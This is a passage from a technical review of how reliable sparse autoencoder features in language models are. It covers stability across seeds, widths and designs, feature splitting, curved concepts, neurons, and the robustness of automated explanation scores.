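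All these rates come from runs that differed only in their seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, fed every run the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues think this makes matches easier to find, so a run with reshuffled data might recover fewer features. Comparing dictionaries that someone else has released can replace retraining only if their seeds differ. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed.

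Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run, for people who can't retrain the dictionary. They trained three TopK dictionaries at each of several sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither. A simple classifier using six statistics from one run reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. An AUC of 0.869 means that, given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier would rank the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

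The best single statistic for predicting whether a feature would return was decoder crowding, the mean cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUC of 0.816. Crowded features returned more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find the isolated features.

A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, its ranking was worse than chance until Lim and colleagues standardised the six statistics on GPT-2's own values, which raised its score to 0.772. They also left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The classifier can help choose which features to examine first, but it can't replace a measured return rate for a feature that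 someone intends to rely on.

Features from several runs can also be combined into a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable features. Some of the chosen features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

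### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by setting groups of features to zero, decoding the rest and putting the result into the model in place of its real activity. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the reconstruction and had only a modest effect on the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

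This experiment is good evidence that unstable features contribute little on average, but weaker evidence about any one of them. It removed features in groups and measured the effect over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare hazard would look unimportant no matter how well it detected that hazard.

Unstable features also tend to track spelling. Their typical explanations were 'the substring "Tro" at the start of words' and names starting with "Mc" or "Mac", while stable features had explanations such as 'the phrase "so as to"' or words related to peace and calmness. Among features with good explanation scores, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. An unstable feature for deception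 or weapons is therefore unusual for its group, and it is worth checking whether it really responds to a few letter patterns.

Stable features get higher explanation scores on average, but a feature with a high score may still not return. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, yet the feature matched to it in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and an unrelated explanation. A single dictionary can therefore lack many features that people would find sensible.

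Gerasimov and colleagues then ran a control showing that retraining can reveal a failure that explanation scores miss. They trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some features still got high explanation scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds.

A high reappearance rate only rules out the random seed as the explanation for a feature; it doesn't show that the feature corresponds to a concept. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, gives the same directions on every run because it uses no random numbers, but few people would conclude that each direction is a concept.

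### Whether an edit carries over

Two features with similar decoder directions can fire on different inputs, in which case removing them has different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's final output on the same images. If δ is the change from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the output error is

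ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with the sums taken over the images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first.

| Model, layer and dictionary size | Pairs that pass, out of 2,560 | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Of those, pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
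| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

No pair passed when Li matched features to dictionaries whose decoder directions had stayed random, or shuffled the matches among trained features. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7. In these three settings, the edit therefore carried over only when the features matched by the strict rule, but between a tenth and two fifths of such matches failed.

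Some simple algebra shows why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. At the layer where the ablation happens, the error between the two removed contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². With c = 0.7 and perfectly matching activations, this is 0.51, twice the limit. To get down to 0.25, c must be at least 0.87. When Li fitted thresholds to a separate setting, the best decoder threshold was 0.96, combined with an encoder threshold of 0.71.

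Someone who has two dictionaries can compute this layer error without running the rest of the model. Its prediction of the full test's result was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. But it can miss real differences. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, so two nearly equal edits had clearly different effects on the model's output. The output error is therefore the better check when the effect of an edit matters.

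Li's percentages may not hold for language models. Li trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images, at most about a million tokens, and more data might have made the features more consistent.

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, 2026) reports that effects can be stable even when features are not. The study used small networks trained to solve differential equations, which output a value at each point in space and time. Features hardly returned across dictionary seeds. The average cosine between matched features was 0.33 to 0.37, and only 1% to 2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. For comparison, the closest of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.27. Yet ablating the feature most closely aligned with a physical quantity had a localised effect, with 80% of the change falling in 32% of the domain on average, against 59% for principal components. Patil and colleagues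 say that this localisation is stable and is therefore a property of the network rather than of one dictionary.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. They measured how stable the localisation was across retrained networks, not across retrained dictionaries of one network. They also say the spread is below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the results they cite for this list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. The ablated layer feeds the output through a single linear step, so the size of the change at each point is the feature's activation there times a constant. Localised effects therefore mean only that the feature fires in a small region, which sparse training encourages in any dictionary. Even if every retrained dictionary had some feature with a localised effect, that wouldn't show that a particular feature's effect would return.

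### Unstable features as one choice of axes

A feature can also fail to return because a dictionary has several equally good ways to describe something real. Suppose a model uses three dimensions of its activity for a family of related concepts. One dictionary might have features along the three axes, while another has one along (1, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.58 with each axis. The matching rule would find no match for that feature, although both dictionaries describe the same space. The rule can also match features that point in different directions. In two dimensions, (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would count as a match for either.

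Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features concentrate in fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the subspace that best fits one dictionary's unstable features also fits those of the others well. Earlier work on dense features also found that the subspace stayed stable while the individual features changed. Gerasimov and colleagues then built 32-dimensional artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 returned about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 returned in nearly every run. The subspaces that the dictionaries learned for the 20 were still more similar across seeds than chance would produce.

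The artificial data show that this mechanism is enough to produce unstable features. It is less clear how much of the instability in GPT-2 it explains, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of it. The shared subspace is large. By their measure, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random direction would have nearly 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of 450 dimensions, so we learn little about a particular feature from finding that it lies mostly within the shared subspace.

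A dictionary with too many features can also change between training runs even when its features are accurate. When Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on artificial data with only 80 true ones, the learned features matched the true ones with a mean cosine of 0.95, but features from two separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each dictionary had room for several good approximations of the same true feature, and these approximations differed between runs.

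If arbitrary axes explain why features fail to return, they might also cause false matches. A feature in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour instead of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations. Stable features and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. For these dictionaries, then, a match usually means that the same feature came back. The test covered only stable features, so it doesn't show whether the unstable ones are alternative axes.

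The reply about axes is plausible for many unstable features, but it justifies trusting the subspace, not the individual feature. This matters most for monitoring. If a feature covers one arbitrary slice of a region, the model may represent the same concept in another part of the region, where that feature stays at zero and a different one fires. A monitor should then read the whole group of features, or at least pass a test on labelled examples that span the concept. Instability is a weaker objection to steering, because adding the decoder direction may move the activity within a region that the model uses, whichever axes the dictionary learned. Only a test of the edit can show whether it has the intended effect.

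## Checking the feature against dictionaries of other sizes and designs

A new seed changes only where training starts, not the loss, so the best possible dictionary is the same for both runs. Changing the dictionary's width (its number of features), its sparsity or its way of enforcing sparsity changes which dictionary is best. A broad direction that is useful in a dictionary of 4,000 features may not be in one of 100,000, where several narrower directions can reconstruct the same activity with fewer features firing at once. A feature that reappears after such a change is therefore less likely to be a product of one developer's settings.

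Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared TopK dictionaries for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of 4,096 features for Google's Gemini embedding model, 87.0% of features had a match after a change of seed, and 72.0% had one after a change from 32 to 128 active features per text. In dictionaries of 512 features, the figures were 91.8% and 76.0%.

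### How a feature splits

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found an early case in a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text.

Peng and colleagues followed one feature through several widths. They ran 200,000 English words through the Gemini model one at a time and, at each width, picked the feature that best identified words starting with "a". This is the share of words on which it fired, by the word's first two letters:

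| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, three narrower features fired in place of the general feature on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. At width 131,072, the narrower features were still there, but the general feature fired on nearly all the words again.

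A monitor built on the general feature at width 2,048 would miss about three quarters of the "ab" words, and comparing decoder directions would not reveal this. The feature's decoder direction was roughly 0.92 times that of the general feature at width 131,072, plus small contributions from other features, which implies a cosine of about 0.9 between the two. Comparing activations on the same texts is a better check for monitoring. Peng and colleagues found that 59.7% of the features at width 4,096 had a match in every larger Gemini dictionary when they compared activations, and 72.6% did when they compared directions.

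They attribute splitting to a shortage of room in the dictionary. Suppose every text about a dog contains a "pet" direction plus a "dog" direction, and every text about a cat contains "pet" plus "cat". With room for one feature, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, which fires on all the texts. With room for two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires on both kinds of text. With room for three, the dictionary can have "pet", "dog" and "cat", but every text then needs two active features instead of one. Sparsity therefore matters as well as width. The dip in the middle of the table disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones.

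### Moving features from one dictionary into another

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones, describing the same things in finer detail. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Their method, called stitching, adds one feature's contribution from a larger dictionary to the reconstruction of a smaller one and checks whether the error falls.

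Let e = x − x̂ be the smaller dictionary's error at one token. Let f be the new feature's activation there and d its decoder direction, with length 1. Ignoring the constant offsets, which hardly differ between these dictionaries, the squared error changes by

‖e − f d‖² − ‖e‖² = f² − 2f (e · d)

This is negative only when e · d is more than f/2, so the feature reduces the error if more than half of what it adds was missing from the reconstruction. If a small dictionary reconstructs the activity (3, 1) as (3, 0), adding a feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 1 cuts the squared error from 1 to 0. Adding one with direction (1, 0) and activation 3 instead gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 10, because the reconstruction now includes the same component twice.

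Leask and colleagues call a larger dictionary's features "novel" if adding them to a smaller dictionary lowers its error, and "reconstruction" features if they overlap with features already there. For GPT-2, a cosine of 0.7 with the nearest decoder direction in the smaller dictionary separated the two kinds fairly well. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the smallest, and adding them cut the smallest dictionary's error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosines of about 0.3. On inputs where this feature fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one. The smaller dictionary was missing information, which a comparison of two dictionaries of the same width would have shown less clearly,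 because 94% of features had a match in that case.

How much a missing match counts against a feature depends on which dictionary is larger. If a feature from a large dictionary has no match in a small one, the small one may have lacked room for it. A feature from a small dictionary with no match in a larger one is more suspect, because the larger one had room for it and training still didn't produce it.

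Some features in the larger dictionaries were each close to several features in a smaller one, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The L1 penalty is also lower for the combined feature. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), the penalty for a blue square at (1, 1) is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features, but √2, about 1.41, with a single feature along the diagonal. Nothing in the loss rewards keeping colour and shape apart, even if the model handles them separately.

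### Breaking features down with a second autoencoder

To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of another one trained on GPT-2. The new autoencoder had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The directions for a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

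The new directions resembled the features of ordinary small dictionaries. When the researchers replaced each one with its nearest feature from a dictionary of similar size, the second autoencoder lost little accuracy. So features in a large dictionary are, at least partly, sums of features that a smaller dictionary would have contained. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

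This is good evidence that many features can be broken into parts, but it doesn't show that the parts are more basic to the model. The breakdown explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts left out much of a typical feature. The four wrong answers in the quiz were random features, which are easy to tell from "scientists" plus "Germany". A direction for Einstein might also lie near one for scientists because the model represents related things in similar ways, even if it uses each direction as a unit. The result matters more for steering than for monitoring, because adding the Einstein direction probably also adds some "scientist" and some "German".

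Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Their tests support this advice. When they used a single feature as a detector on eight labelled datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. When they ablated sets of features to remove one concept and leave others alone, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size.

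### Features that persist in every larger dictionary

Peng and colleagues are more hopeful about large dictionaries. They assume that a model builds every activity vector from a fixed stock of atomic features, using at most K at a time. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all atomic features rarer than the m-th most common. They prove that, if the data are varied enough and the dictionary allows K active features, a well-trained dictionary of m features recovers atomic feature i whenever

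p_i ≥ C T(m)

for some constant C that doesn't depend on m. T(m) shrinks as m grows, so wider dictionaries should keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, as they acknowledge. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of m. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered far more.

The theory predicts that many features persist. Here, a feature counts as persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary trained on the same data, using one-to-one matching and a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The dictionary widths double at each step, from 512 to 131,072, so features in a narrow dictionary must match in more dictionaries than features in a wide one. The second embedding model is Nvidia's Nemotron.

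| Width | Larger dictionaries to match | Matched after a change of seed (Gemini) | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At width 512, nearly every Gemini feature survived a new seed, but about two fifths failed the persistence test, so it caught many features that retraining at the same width would have passed. At width 32,768, a new seed alone lost almost as many features as the two larger dictionaries did, so the persistence test may add little there. The test is also most lenient at that width, because it makes only two comparisons, and applying it to the widest dictionary requires training a wider one.

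Rare features are less likely to persist. For widths of 16,384 and above, the frequency of strong activation predicted persistence with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. This fits the theory, but it complicates safety monitoring, where the concept of interest is often rare. A feature for a rare hazard might fail to persist only because the larger dictionaries are still too small to include features that rare.

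Another hard test is whether a feature reappears when the dictionary is trained on different text. Between pairs of dictionaries trained on different mixtures of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, of principal components fitted to the same mixtures. Fitting principal components to the same data always gives the same components, so a method's repeatability alone cannot explain why the dictionary features matched.

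The two groups disagree about what very large dictionaries contain. Leask and colleagues found combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect combinations to split into atomic features as width grows, if enough features can fire at once. The GPT-2 dictionaries averaged 35 to 44 active features at every width from 768 to 98,304. By the reasoning of the pet example, that limit would push a large dictionary towards combinations, so the GPT-2 results neither refute nor support the theory. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, not the residual stream of a model that writes text. Someone comparing widths should therefore also vary the number of active features before attributing a missing match to the feature.

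### Curved concepts with several valid descriptions

The checks above treat a concept as a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature, colour and the day of the week. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activity for each concept lies near a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. The days of the week form a loop. Moving the activity from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses this geometry.

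Dictionaries can disagree without any of them being wrong, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same points. For example, if the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, with Monday at 0°, three features at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct every point with at most two active at a time. Three features at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same. The nearest directions in the two sets are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, so the usual matching rule would find no matches.

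Another dictionary might have seven features, one for each day. Its Monday feature has a cosine of 1 with the first dictionary's 0° feature, but the two would make very different monitors. The Monday feature fires only on Monday, while the 0° feature fires on every point within 120° of Monday, which includes five of the seven days.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent such a concept. A small fixed group of features can span the whole space that contains it, or many features can each cover a small stretch, which they call tiling. They trained dictionaries of five designs and found a mixture of the two. Adding features to a group kept increasing the share of a concept's variance it explained, well after the group had more features than the concept has dimensions, so the dictionaries were using more features than necessary. For years, most dictionaries had some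 features that fired on a particular last digit and others that tracked the decade. For days of the week, TopK dictionaries tended to divide the space by angle and L1 dictionaries by straight cuts. So when dictionaries of two designs represent such a concept differently, part of the difference comes from the designs.

They suggest that this explains much of the instability across runs. The mechanism is plausible, but they didn't measure what share of unmatched features belong to curved concepts. It does give a reason to look for other features that cover the same concept before discarding an unmatched one. Decoder cosine works poorly for this search because features on different stretches of a curve can point in quite different directions. In a small test with three concepts and three features for each, decoder cosine failed to group the features correctly. Grouping them by how often one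 feature fires given that another does worked much better, as did a statistical model of which features fire together or exclude each other.

Steering along one feature can also push the activity off the curve. Monday is at (1, 0), and the 120° feature points along (−0.5, 0.87). Adding the feature to Monday with a coefficient of 1 gives a point on the circle at 60°. A coefficient of 2 gives (0, 1.73), which is well outside the circle, where the model's activity for days doesn't normally fall.

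### Agreement that comes from a shared seed

Matches can also overstate agreement when dictionaries share a random seed, as those in the first Gemma Scope release do. If two of these dictionaries have the same width and are initialized the same way, features with the same index start with the same random direction. These features are more likely to be close together after training than features that started apart. A high match rate between Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width but different sparsity may therefore partly reflect their shared initialization.

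Counting the matched features that have the same index number in both dictionaries can reveal whether training started from the same random weights. With unrelated seeds, a one-to-one matching should pair only about one feature with its own number by chance, whatever the width. Hundreds of such pairs would suggest a shared starting point. When the widths differ, whether a shared seed produces these pairs depends on how the code fills matrices of different sizes. Leask and colleagues repeated their stitching on Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, where they had to lower the cosine threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 to separate novel features from overlapping ones.

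In a stronger check, Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller Gemini dictionaries from other seeds and compared them with the same larger ones. Persistence changed little, going from 59.2% to 57.2% at width 512, from 72.6% to 72.7% at 4,096 and from 48.5% to 48.8% at 32,768. If shared starting directions had inflated the original figures, new seeds should have lowered them noticeably.

### Using the model's own neurons

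Researchers can avoid choosing a dictionary's width, sparsity and seed by using neurons, which are already part of the model. After fine-tuning, researchers can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, as Shone and Dunlap do, without having to work out which neurons correspond.

The case for neurons is much stronger than it was in 2023. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually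 requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A single neuron may therefore be too small a unit for removing a piece of knowledge.

The size of a model affects how specific its neurons are. In the image models that Cammarata trained, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. This resembles feature splitting, but someone monitoring a particular model can't change how many neurons it has. A concept may also have no neuron of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra concepts into the residual stream but not into the neurons. If so, a dictionary trained on the residual stream may find directions that no single neuron matches.

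Comparisons across dictionary seeds and widths don't apply to neurons, but the other tests do. Density needs a different definition, because a neuron's activation in a modern language model is almost never exactly zero, and both positive and negative values can matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which suggests counting those two ranges separately. Explanations also need testing. The descriptions in that study predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is much easier to rule out than a passage on a closely related subject. Detection and steering need separate tests, as the "John" neuron shows.

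## Scoring a written explanation against chance

Most people know a feature only by its label, which a language model probably wrote. Dictionaries have too many features to label by hand, so researchers have one language model write each label and another test it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that this leaves language models checking language models, with no correct answer to compare against. The test produces an explanation score, which is the usual evidence that a label is right. The score carries information, but researchers have also obtained high scores from dictionaries with random parts and from untrained models.

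### From firing examples to a score

Many later studies build on the procedure of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. Run the model over ten million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fires, mark the tokens it fires on, and list how strongly it fires on each.
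3. Ask a language model (they used Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give a language model the description and a fresh set of passages, and ask it where the feature fires.

The fourth step has three common versions. In simulation, the language model predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations b and the actual ones a:

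r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

In detection, the language model reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. In half of these passages the marks are on tokens where the feature fires, and in the other half they are on tokens where it doesn't. Both scores are usually an accuracy or an AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

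Simulation is the oldest scoring method and the most expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

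The three scores can differ widely for the same description. The description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it was right about the kind of word but too vague to pick out the passages where the feature fired. Another description, about web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the language model could recognise a link but not predict which part of it the feature fired on. Detection matters more for flagging whole passages, while fuzzing and simulation matter more for highlighting words.

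### What a detection score of 0.85 means

Suppose a language model reads the description of a feature and classifies 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it is silent. It gets 90 of the first kind right and 80 of the second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares:

½ (90/100 + 80/100) = 0.85

A language model that always answered yes would be right on all 100 passages where the correct answer is yes and on none of the 100 where it is no, so it would score 0.5. With only 200 passages, the score of 0.85 is imprecise. Its standard error is ½ √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.025, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90.

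The larger problem is that the feature fires in half of the test passages but in almost no ordinary text. If it fires in one ordinary passage in 1,000, then a million passages include 1,000 where it fires and 999,000 where it doesn't. At the rates above, the description would fit 900 of the first group and 199,800 of the second, so the feature would fire in fewer than one in 200 of the passages that fit its description. Even zero errors on 100 test passages where the feature doesn't fire would be consistent with a true error rate of about 3%, and at that rate the feature would still fire in only about 3% of the passages that fit.

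The silent passages are also too easy. Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random silent passage is unlikely to contain the word that the feature responds to. For example, a feature might fire on the word "plus" only in job adverts, while its description is just "the word 'plus'". If one passage in 100 contains the word and the feature fires in a tenth of those, the description fits every firing passage and only about one in 100 silent ones. It scores about 0.995, even though it is wrong about nine in ten passages that contain the word. A fairer test would use silent passages on which neighbouring features fire. In earlier work that Paulo and colleagues cite, many descriptions did not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

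A low score can also mislead, because the description may be at fault rather than the feature. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues generated a description from only the strongest examples and got "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.74 on detection. A description generated from examples of all strengths also covered the feature's firing on "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the description from the strongest examples scored higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.54. It therefore makes sense to generate a description both ways, keep the one that scores higher, and score it again on new passages, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

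Kim and colleagues built a tool to tell bad features from bad descriptions. It shows descriptions from three language models and scores from three metrics side by side. A person decides whether the descriptions missed a spelling pattern, missed the context, or had no coherent pattern to find. Agreement among the language models is some evidence for a description, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share the same biases.

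### How much the procedure moves the score

Each step involves choices that have nothing to do with the feature. To measure how much these matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one choice at a time. They varied the text, the random draw of firing examples, the language model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. They then computed the intraclass correlation, which compares the variance between features with the variance within a feature when only the procedure changes:

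ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score whatever the procedure, and 0 means that the scores contain no lasting differences between features. By the convention they follow, anything below 0.5 is poor and anything above 0.75 is good. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

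| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of firing examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying, because a new random draw from the same text should make little difference. Instead, almost no differences between features' simulation scores were stable across draws, and few differences between their detection scores were. The ten features with the best scores on one draw overlapped with the best ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. This instability isn't visible in the average scores, since mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora. It isn't visible in the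 descriptions either, because their wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

Poor agreement between corpora is easier to explain, because a feature may really behave differently on computer code and on encyclopaedia articles. But that explanation is weak for two corpora of general web text, and scores disagreed between those too.

van der Ben and colleagues conclude that detection is the most stable score and that fuzzing is unreliable throughout. The table only partly supports this, because fuzzing held up better than detection on a new draw of examples, on both models. The best evidence against fuzzing is the last row, where rewording a description without changing its meaning reshuffled the scores.

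They also compared three dictionary designs. For simulation scores on Pythia, which examples were drawn explained 59% of the variance, while dictionary design explained less than 7%. On Apertus, design explained at most 11% of the variance. That was for detection scores, where the choice of corpus explained 50%. Two papers may therefore report different scores for their dictionaries only because their evaluation procedures differed.

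Averaging over draws helps if the errors are independent. With n draws, the reliability of the average is n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC). Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.178, so it takes 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75. No number of draws would help for simulation, because its ICC is about zero.

A careful procedure may do better than these results suggest, because each corpus had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about three times in such a sample, but about 100 times in the ten million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring on several draws, and distrusting the scores if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance. A single run is not enough reason to prefer one feature over another.

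### Scoring well without the explanation

An explanation's score should depend on the explanation's content. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this with simple rules that use only the layout of the test passages, not their words or the explanation.

The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with their descriptions and scores. For GPT-2 features, its passages where a feature fires are 17 tokens long and cut around the token where it fires most strongly, which is the ninth token in 91.3% of them. In passages where the feature is silent, the software marks tokens at positions fixed by a seed, and these almost never include the ninth. So Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked". Over 1,001 scoring runs on 500 random features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language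 models that read the descriptions.

This figure depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the software's code, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. If the marks in silent passages fall at random positions instead, the rule scores 0.880 and no longer clearly beats the language models. But silent passages also have more marks on average (3.6, against 1.9 in the other passages), and a rule based only on the number of marks scores 0.969. A similar rule scored 0.981 on newer scoring runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, where the language models scored 0.794.

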